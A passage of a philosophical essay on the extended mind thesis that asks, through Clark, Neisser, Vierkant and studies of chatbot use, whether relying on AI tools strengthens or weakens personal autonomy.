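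These results support Dennett's suspicion that people often invent their reasons afterwards. The inner account may still influence what people do, since they can act on an account that is mistaken. Hall and colleagues conclude that if misleading information can fool people about their own minds, better information should help them.

### Do selves extend as well as minds?

A person may control a system that includes tools without the tools being part of the self, just as a rider controls a horse. Whether the tools are part of the self depends partly on what a self is, and Heersmink distinguishes three kinds. A minimal self is the subject of experience at a given moment, and newborn babies presumably have one. A cognitive self can also think, remember and reflect. A narrative self has a life story built from memories. Heersmink places the self that Clark and Chalmers extend "in between" the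 minimal and the narrative self and calls it cognitive, because the system extended in Otto's case is the one that stores his beliefs.

Heersmink argues that narrative selves extend beyond the individual, since people rely on photographs, souvenirs and each other to remember their lives. In one study he cites, a husband and wife had each forgotten the name of a show from their honeymoon more than forty years earlier. As they talked, the wife mentioned one of the performers, and the husband then remembered the title.

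Robert Wilson accepts that minds extend but objects to the cognitive version, saying that the one who *has* the beliefs is still a living organism. Heersmink answers that Clark and Chalmers never claimed to extend the subject of experience. That is true, but Wilson was also asking who has the beliefs, and "Otto and his notebook" is an odd answer. Eric Olson, who thinks that people are animals, points out that if the notebook is part of Otto, Otto is not a biological organism.

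Lynne Rudder Baker worries that if tools were part of the self, people would become "temporary hybrids", made of different parts whenever they picked up something new. This matters for self-control because a resolution made on Monday is only worth making if the same person is there to keep it on Friday. Heersmink concedes the objection has some force, but notes that many photographs and marriages last for decades and can give a person's story more stability than memory alone.

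In *Visceral Extension and the Beast-Machine*, Neisser (2024) grants that a notebook or phone may be part of someone's thinking but denies that this makes it part of the self. He builds on the neuroscientist Anil Seth's proposal that the feeling of being a self comes from the predictions the brain uses to keep the body stable. Neisser suggests that a device joins the self only when it connects with the brain mechanisms that regulate or sense the body. If only internal regulation such as control of heart rate counts, extended selves will be very rare and perhaps limited to a few medical devices. If the sense of the body's position also counts, Ewing's leg plausibly qualifies. Otto's notebook does not qualify under either standard. Neisser thinks the difference could matter in law, where tampering with a notebook might resemble misuse of personal data, while tampering with a true extension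 of the self might be closer to assault.

His proposal fits the evidence that tools can change the body schema, but it leaves out much of what people care about in a self. Heersmink reports experiments in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols used stories about brain transplants and reincarnation to ask people what matters most to someone's identity. People chose moral traits such as honesty and loyalty over memories and perceptual abilities. This is evidence about what people believe, and they may be mistaken. But if they are right, a museum's address and a steady heart rate are not what matters most about who someone is.

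Clark's argument about control does not depend on settling this. Someone who agrees with Neisser can accept everything Clark says about walking robots and hidden processes, and add that the person is controlling something else.

### Does willpower extend?

Fabio Paglieri argues that outside props can extend self-control but not willpower. Vierkant (2014) describes this argument and tries to answer it in *Mental Muscles and the Extended Will*. A person can avoid eating a cake by locking the fridge and giving a friend the key, or by leaving the fridge open and resisting. On Paglieri's account, resisting takes effort and improves with practice, and the person remains in control throughout. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without jumping overboard. Once the ropes were tight, he needed no effort, but he couldn't have freed himself if the ship had started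 to sink. Paglieri concludes that ropes and willpower are different means to the same end.

In reply, Vierkant adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's view that willpower consists in actively keeping a resolution by refusing to reconsider it. For example, a woman drives to the pub, having resolved to stay under the legal alcohol limit. As she gets close to it, she starts to notice reasons for another drink, such as the short drive and the quiet roads. She uses willpower if she refuses to weigh these reasons, perhaps by repeating to herself why she made the resolution.

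Vierkant combines this with a distinction from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi. People can't make a judgment just by choosing to, because they judge according to the reasons they see. But they can deliberately manage the conditions under which they judge, for instance by making notes or directing their attention. Vierkant argues that refusing to reconsider is management of this kind. The woman restrains her later judgment, much as Odysseus restrained his body. Vierkant concludes that the will may always be extended, because it always works on an environment distinct from the agent, "even if this environment sometimes happens to be within the skull".

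This is a good reply to the idea that willpower is direct and everything else is a trick, since many cases fall in between, such as looking away from the cake or turning on the television. But if an environment inside the skull counts, "extended" no longer means what Clark meant by it. Vierkant has shown that inner and outer self-control are similar, but not that the mind extends to the fridge. His reply also relies on an interpretation of Holton that he admits Holton may not share. As for flexibility, Vierkant points out that one can always phone the friend who has the key, which works in this case but depends on having such a friend.

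### A cigarette case that counts

Hall and colleagues want technology to help people keep resolutions, because ordinary methods are often too weak. They give the example of a young African American man who vowed to pay the Ku Klux Klan $20 for every cigarette he smoked. The threat was powerful, but nothing would have made him pay. People also lose track of what they are doing. Hall and colleagues point out that smoking the day's 24th cigarette is very different from knowing that it is the 24th. They propose using sensors to give people better information about themselves, and building some of the motivation for a goal into stable features of their surroundings.

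A smoker might resolve to have no more than ten cigarettes a day and buy an electronic case to hold them. On one setting, the case shows the day's count whenever she opens it. On the other, it locks after the tenth cigarette until morning.

Clark could treat both settings as ecological control. She chose the limit, the case reliably handles the details, and she doesn't need to understand its electronics. Whether the case is part of her is a separate question, and for Clark it depends on how far she has built the case into her routines. Neisser would say it is not part of her, however much she relies on it, because it isn't connected to the way her brain regulates or senses her body.

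Ismael's account favours the counter. The smoker can use the number to correct her picture of her own day and to decide whether to have another cigarette. The lock works whether or not she thinks about it, although she used the same picture of herself when she decided to turn it on. For Paglieri, she still needs willpower to resist the eleventh cigarette with the counter, but not with the lock. Vierkant would say she is managing her later choices in both cases, just as she would be if she refused to think about smoking.

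Even pigeons can use something like the lock. In experiments that Hall and colleagues describe, pigeons preferred two morsels of food after 14 seconds to one after 10. When the experimenters let them choose again at the 10-second mark, they switched to the single morsel, which they could now have at once. But when they had a button that removed this second choice, they consistently pecked it. Hall and colleagues conclude that the intelligence lay as much in the equipment as in the birds. A pigeon can therefore bind itself without anything like Ismael's map, as long as someone else has designed the options.

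Unlike the pigeon, the smoker can ask whether ten is the right limit and change it. So it matters who can reset the lock. If she can do so the next morning, when the craving has passed, the limit is still hers. If only the manufacturer can, the case may work just as reliably and its workings will be no more hidden than before, but she can no longer revise the limit.

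## Does relying on AI add to a person's autonomy or take from it?

*Re-Inventing Ourselves* raises the question of how to tell genuine enhancement from "pernicious encroachment", but Clark leaves it to a much longer debate. The smoker who can't reset her own cigarette case faces this question. One possible answer is based on autonomy, a person's ability to direct their life by their own aims and judgments. On this view, a tool enhances people when it helps them pursue their own aims, and encroaches when it replaces their aims or judgments with someone else's.

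Besides the argument from hidden processes, Clark gives two reasons for cautious optimism. One is that people have always remade their own minds. Each generation builds surroundings that shape how its children learn to think, and those children build new surroundings for their own children. He quotes a remark attributed to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that "most human intelligence is artificial intelligence anyway".

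History suggests that relying on tools is not harmful in itself. In the New Scientist article *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Frankel (2025) recalls the story that Socrates distrusted writing because he thought it would weaken people's memories, a fear that now looks misplaced. But unlike an AI system, an alphabet has no owner who can change it overnight for everyone who uses it.

Clark also hopes that people will choose their tools more carefully once they see those tools as part of who they are. He compares this to the slogan "you are what you eat", which helped people recognise how much food affects their health. He wants research on human happiness to guide how companies design and market new technology. But most people know that diet matters, and many still eat badly, partly because unhealthy food is often cheap and companies advertise it heavily. Choosing carefully also requires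 knowing what is in the product, and few users of AI know what its maker trained it to do.

### What Clark says about AI

Clark has given different answers about whether AI will become part of people's minds. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes an interview in which Clark expects people to "routinely extend our minds" with personalised AI soon. In Dropbox's *The Mind at Work* (2021), he predicts that personal AIs will "fall just short of becoming parts of my mind", although he would be lost without his. If so, people can depend heavily on a tool that is not part of their minds.

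More recently, Clark told Frankel that users should treat generative AI, such as ChatGPT, like a colleague who "sometimes has great ideas, but sometimes is entirely off the rails". He rarely counts other people as parts of someone's mind, so the comparison suggests that he still places AI just outside the user's mind.

Clark's main advice is to think about a subject before asking an AI about it. He says this makes "a huge difference" to how interesting, original and well structured people's essays are. He thinks it is safe for people to be a little lazy when gathering publicly available information, as long as they double-check the result. But he warns that "offloading begets offloading", because people who hand over more of their thinking may get less practice and then hand over still more. He also worries that a power cut or cyberattack could suddenly leave people without services they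 have come to think with.

Clark also gives a collective reason for restraint in using AI. Developers train AI on human writing, so if people stop writing new and interesting things, models will train more and more on their own output and could get worse. Researchers call this model collapse. Models have kept improving since he said this, so the danger remains hypothetical.

According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive AI-assisted information seeking, Clark called in a 2025 article on generative AI for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep delegation from weakening a person's own thinking. *Doom Researching* distinguishes several degrees of delegation. Suppose a man is choosing a care home for his mother. He can ask a chatbot to find each home's fees, which leaves the judgment to him. He can have it summarise the inspection reports instead of reading them,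 which replaces some of his own thinking. Or he can ask what should matter most in a care home and adopt the answer without further thought.

*Doom Researching* already counts the summary as substitution, while Clark would apparently allow it if the man checks it. Adopting the chatbot's priorities is the clearest threat to his autonomy, because he no longer sets his own aims. Asking it about priorities, as people often ask their friends, is harmless as long as he still weighs the answer.

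Clark told Dropbox that schools at every level should teach a theory of knowledge suited to digital systems, so he doesn't leave everything to individual users. His 2007 requirement that equipment stay under its user's intentional control also gives designers a standard.

An experiment with a chatbot helps show what that control involves. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask in *ChatGPT, extended* whether an AI could itself have an extended mind. They describe Digital Andy, which combines one of OpenAI's language models with a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words. When a user asks a question, an app searches the store for the most relevant passages and sends them to the model along with the question.

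The paper concludes that the store is not part of an extended mind. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app picks out the passages that the model receives. The model could equally be called a component of the app. This is the conclusion of Smart, the lead author, and according to a footnote the three co-authors disagree about how much the point matters. Clark's contribution was to review and edit the paper and give feedback.

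Someone who asks a chatbot for help is in Otto's position. Someone who spends the day approving drafts that an AI system sends them is closer to Digital Andy's position, and may be more a component of the system than the person in control of it. But who starts the exchange can't settle the question. Smart and colleagues also consider George, a helper who looks things up for Otto, and allow that he might count as part of Otto's extended mind if he anticipates what Otto needs. An AI assistant that offers help unasked could likewise count as part of its user's extended mind if it responds to the user's needs and not to someone else's.

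### How a chatbot differs from a notebook

Otto's notebook contains only what Otto wrote in it, whereas a chatbot produces new sentences. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person intends and directs and what outside processes contribute. When a writer accepts an AI's ending for her sentence, the words may suit her purpose without being her idea.

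This weakens the comparison with Otto, but a tool that supplies new content could still count as part of the mind, since Clark and Chalmers did not insist that Otto consciously accept each entry in his notebook. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that later supporters of the extended mind hold that tools can complement the brain instead of doing the same job. Clark could add that flashes of insight also come from processes a person can't inspect. A person's autonomy depends on what they do with an idea once they have it.

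*The extended hollowed mind* argues that people who leave it to language models to combine information and to build and evaluate arguments may never develop the ability to do these things themselves. It accepts the comparison with calculators and search engines when an AI looks something up or follows a procedure. Ecological control works by leaving details to reliable parts, but if a person also leaves the evaluation to the tool, it is hard to see how they would notice that the tool was serving their goals badly.

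A chatbot can also be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so it is risky to trust one automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance as the main way teams of humans and AI fail. Anyone who uses a language model well will therefore not trust it that way, and the paper concludes that such a model is "consulted, not extended".

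Clark could reply that his 2007 account of incorporation requires only that a person take the availability of information for granted, not its truth. A practised user might ask a question and check the answer against another source without deciding each time to do so. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which does not require automatic trust. The paper warns that users may gradually lose their own ability, become dependent, or be manipulated through the tool.

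People could in principle learn when to trust a chatbot. In *Extending the Predictive Mind*, Clark argues that the brain selects outside resources by predicting what would follow from using them. But good predictions depend on finding out about mistakes. A monkey whose rake is too short can see that the food hasn't moved, but a man who relies on a chatbot's wrong summary of an inspection report may never find out that it was wrong.

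Telling users to be careful may have limited effect. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes that people attribute understanding to chatbots because only living beings could converse fluently throughout human evolution. If this is right, the tendency will persist even in users who know that the system has no mind. Macrine therefore favours redesigning interfaces over educating users. The proposal is a hypothesis, but it challenges Clark's emphasis on good habits and schooling.

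The Digital Andy app lists the passages behind each of its chatbot's answers. This let Smart and colleagues find out why the chatbot had no information about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched his writings in long sections, but did when it searched them paragraph by paragraph. With such a list, a user can at least check what material the chatbot was given.

A chatbot's owners can change, restrict or withdraw it, whereas normally only Otto edits his notebook. This makes it harder for a chatbot to meet the condition that the resource be reliably available, and what a user has learned about the tool can go out of date. The brain can adjust to altered equipment, as the monkeys did with the slow robot arm, but they could see on the screen that something had changed, while a chatbot's user may get no sign of a change.

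*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) treats such interference as a matter of cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mental processes. If an AI system is part of the surroundings in which someone thinks, restricting it also restricts the conditions of their thinking. The argument is meant to hold even if the system only supports the mind without being part of it, so Rupert could accept it as readily as Clark. It allows changes whose justification is in proportion to the disruption they cause, and correcting a dangerous fault would often be justification enough.

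The owner's interests are a more serious problem, because people can be very confident in records that someone else has altered. Frankel describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo where volunteers memorised a list of words and typed it out as a memory aid. The researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. If people can miss a change to a plain list they typed themselves, they are unlikely to notice one in a long conversation that a company controls.

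Suppose the company behind the chatbot earns a commission from one chain of care homes, and the chatbot recommends that chain first. The man may believe he is choosing entirely by his own standards. Clark's argument from hidden processes doesn't help here, because the processes hidden in the man's own brain don't serve a company's commercial interests. A chatbot tuned to raise its owner's profits may also be badly tuned for its user.

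A defender could point out that people also rely on doctors, shopkeepers and friends, who all have interests of their own. But people usually have some idea of what those interests are, and they can ask someone else. Stronge's *The ethics of extension* uses the extended view of the mind to question the role of Big Tech, including who owns and controls the tools people think with. That view makes the complaint more serious, because a company that owns such a tool might own part of a person's mind.

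Harm doesn't require a commercial motive, either. *Hallucinating with AI* argues that some delusions are distributed between a person and a chatbot. Clark can accept this because he calls mergers between people and tools neutral, but it means that a close fit between the two is not evidence that the person is better off.

### What studies of reliance have measured

Most of the studies that Frankel reports measure knowledge, effort or judgment rather than autonomy. In one, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,100 volunteers to research how to plant a vegetable garden, using either a standard web search or ChatGPT, and then write a short essay giving advice. Those who used ChatGPT tended to write shorter essays with fewer references to facts. Melumad and Yun conclude that these volunteers learned more passively and understood less, because the AI had already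 put the information together for them. But the researchers chose both the task and the tool, so the experiment can't show whether anyone lost control of their own aims.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group wrote unaided, another could use Google, and a third could use ChatGPT. Activity in different parts of the brain was most closely linked in the unaided group and least closely linked in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also found it harder to quote from their essays afterwards.

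On Clark's theory, we should expect brain activity to drop somewhat when a tool takes over part of a task, and Kosmyna accepts that less activity need not mean less involvement. The difficulty with quoting is better evidence that something was lost, though quoting is a test of memory. In a follow-up, people who had written an essay without help wrote a second version with ChatGPT, and their brain connectivity stayed high. This fits Clark's advice to think first, but they had already worked through the subject, so it is hard to separate the benefit of thinking first from the effect of familiarity.

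A survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University bears more directly on judgment. Among the 319 scientists, software developers, managers and consultants surveyed, those with more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically while using it. These findings rest on people's own accounts of their thinking. Confident users might also have been giving the AI easier work, which needed less scrutiny.

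Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School used questionnaires and interviews to study 666 people. Those aged 17 to 25 scored about 45% lower on critical thinking than those over 46, and were 40% to 45% more likely to say they relied on AI. Gerlich suspects over-reliance weakens critical thinking. But the study shows only a correlation, and some research suggests that critical thinking is still developing in adolescence. Aaron French of Kennesaw State University told Frankel, "We don't have the evidence yet."

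For Clark, even firm evidence that people who rely on AI have weaker unaided skills would not settle whether they are less autonomous. Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, but with it he goes where he wants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends asking both what a tool does to the unaided person and what the person and tool achieve together. To judge autonomy, we also need to ask whose aims they are achieving. Researchers have begun to develop measures that come closer to answering that question, and *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* presents a scale for how well people preserve their "cognitive autonomy" when they work with AI.

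Unaided skill still matters to autonomy indirectly. The man choosing a care home can judge a summary better if he has read a few inspection reports himself. Someone who can no longer write without an assistant will find it hard to stop using it when its owner changes it or raises the price. Clark's theory doesn't imply that people should let their skills go. Smart and colleagues imagine Inga looking up the museum's address in a notebook even though she could have remembered it. They argue that the notebook can still be part of her thinking.

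Refusing AI can also reduce people's control over their lives. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) describes a dilemma between "loss of autonomy" and "loss of agency" as people increasingly use AI to stay competitive. A person who avoids AI may keep their own judgment but be less able to act on it.

People with Alzheimer's disease, like Otto, could gain the most. The psychologist Lauren Richmond told Frankel that offloading may benefit people in cognitive decline, and a good assistant might let someone with Alzheimer's manage their own affairs for longer. But they would also be among the least able to notice when the assistant was wrong or had begun to serve someone else's interests.
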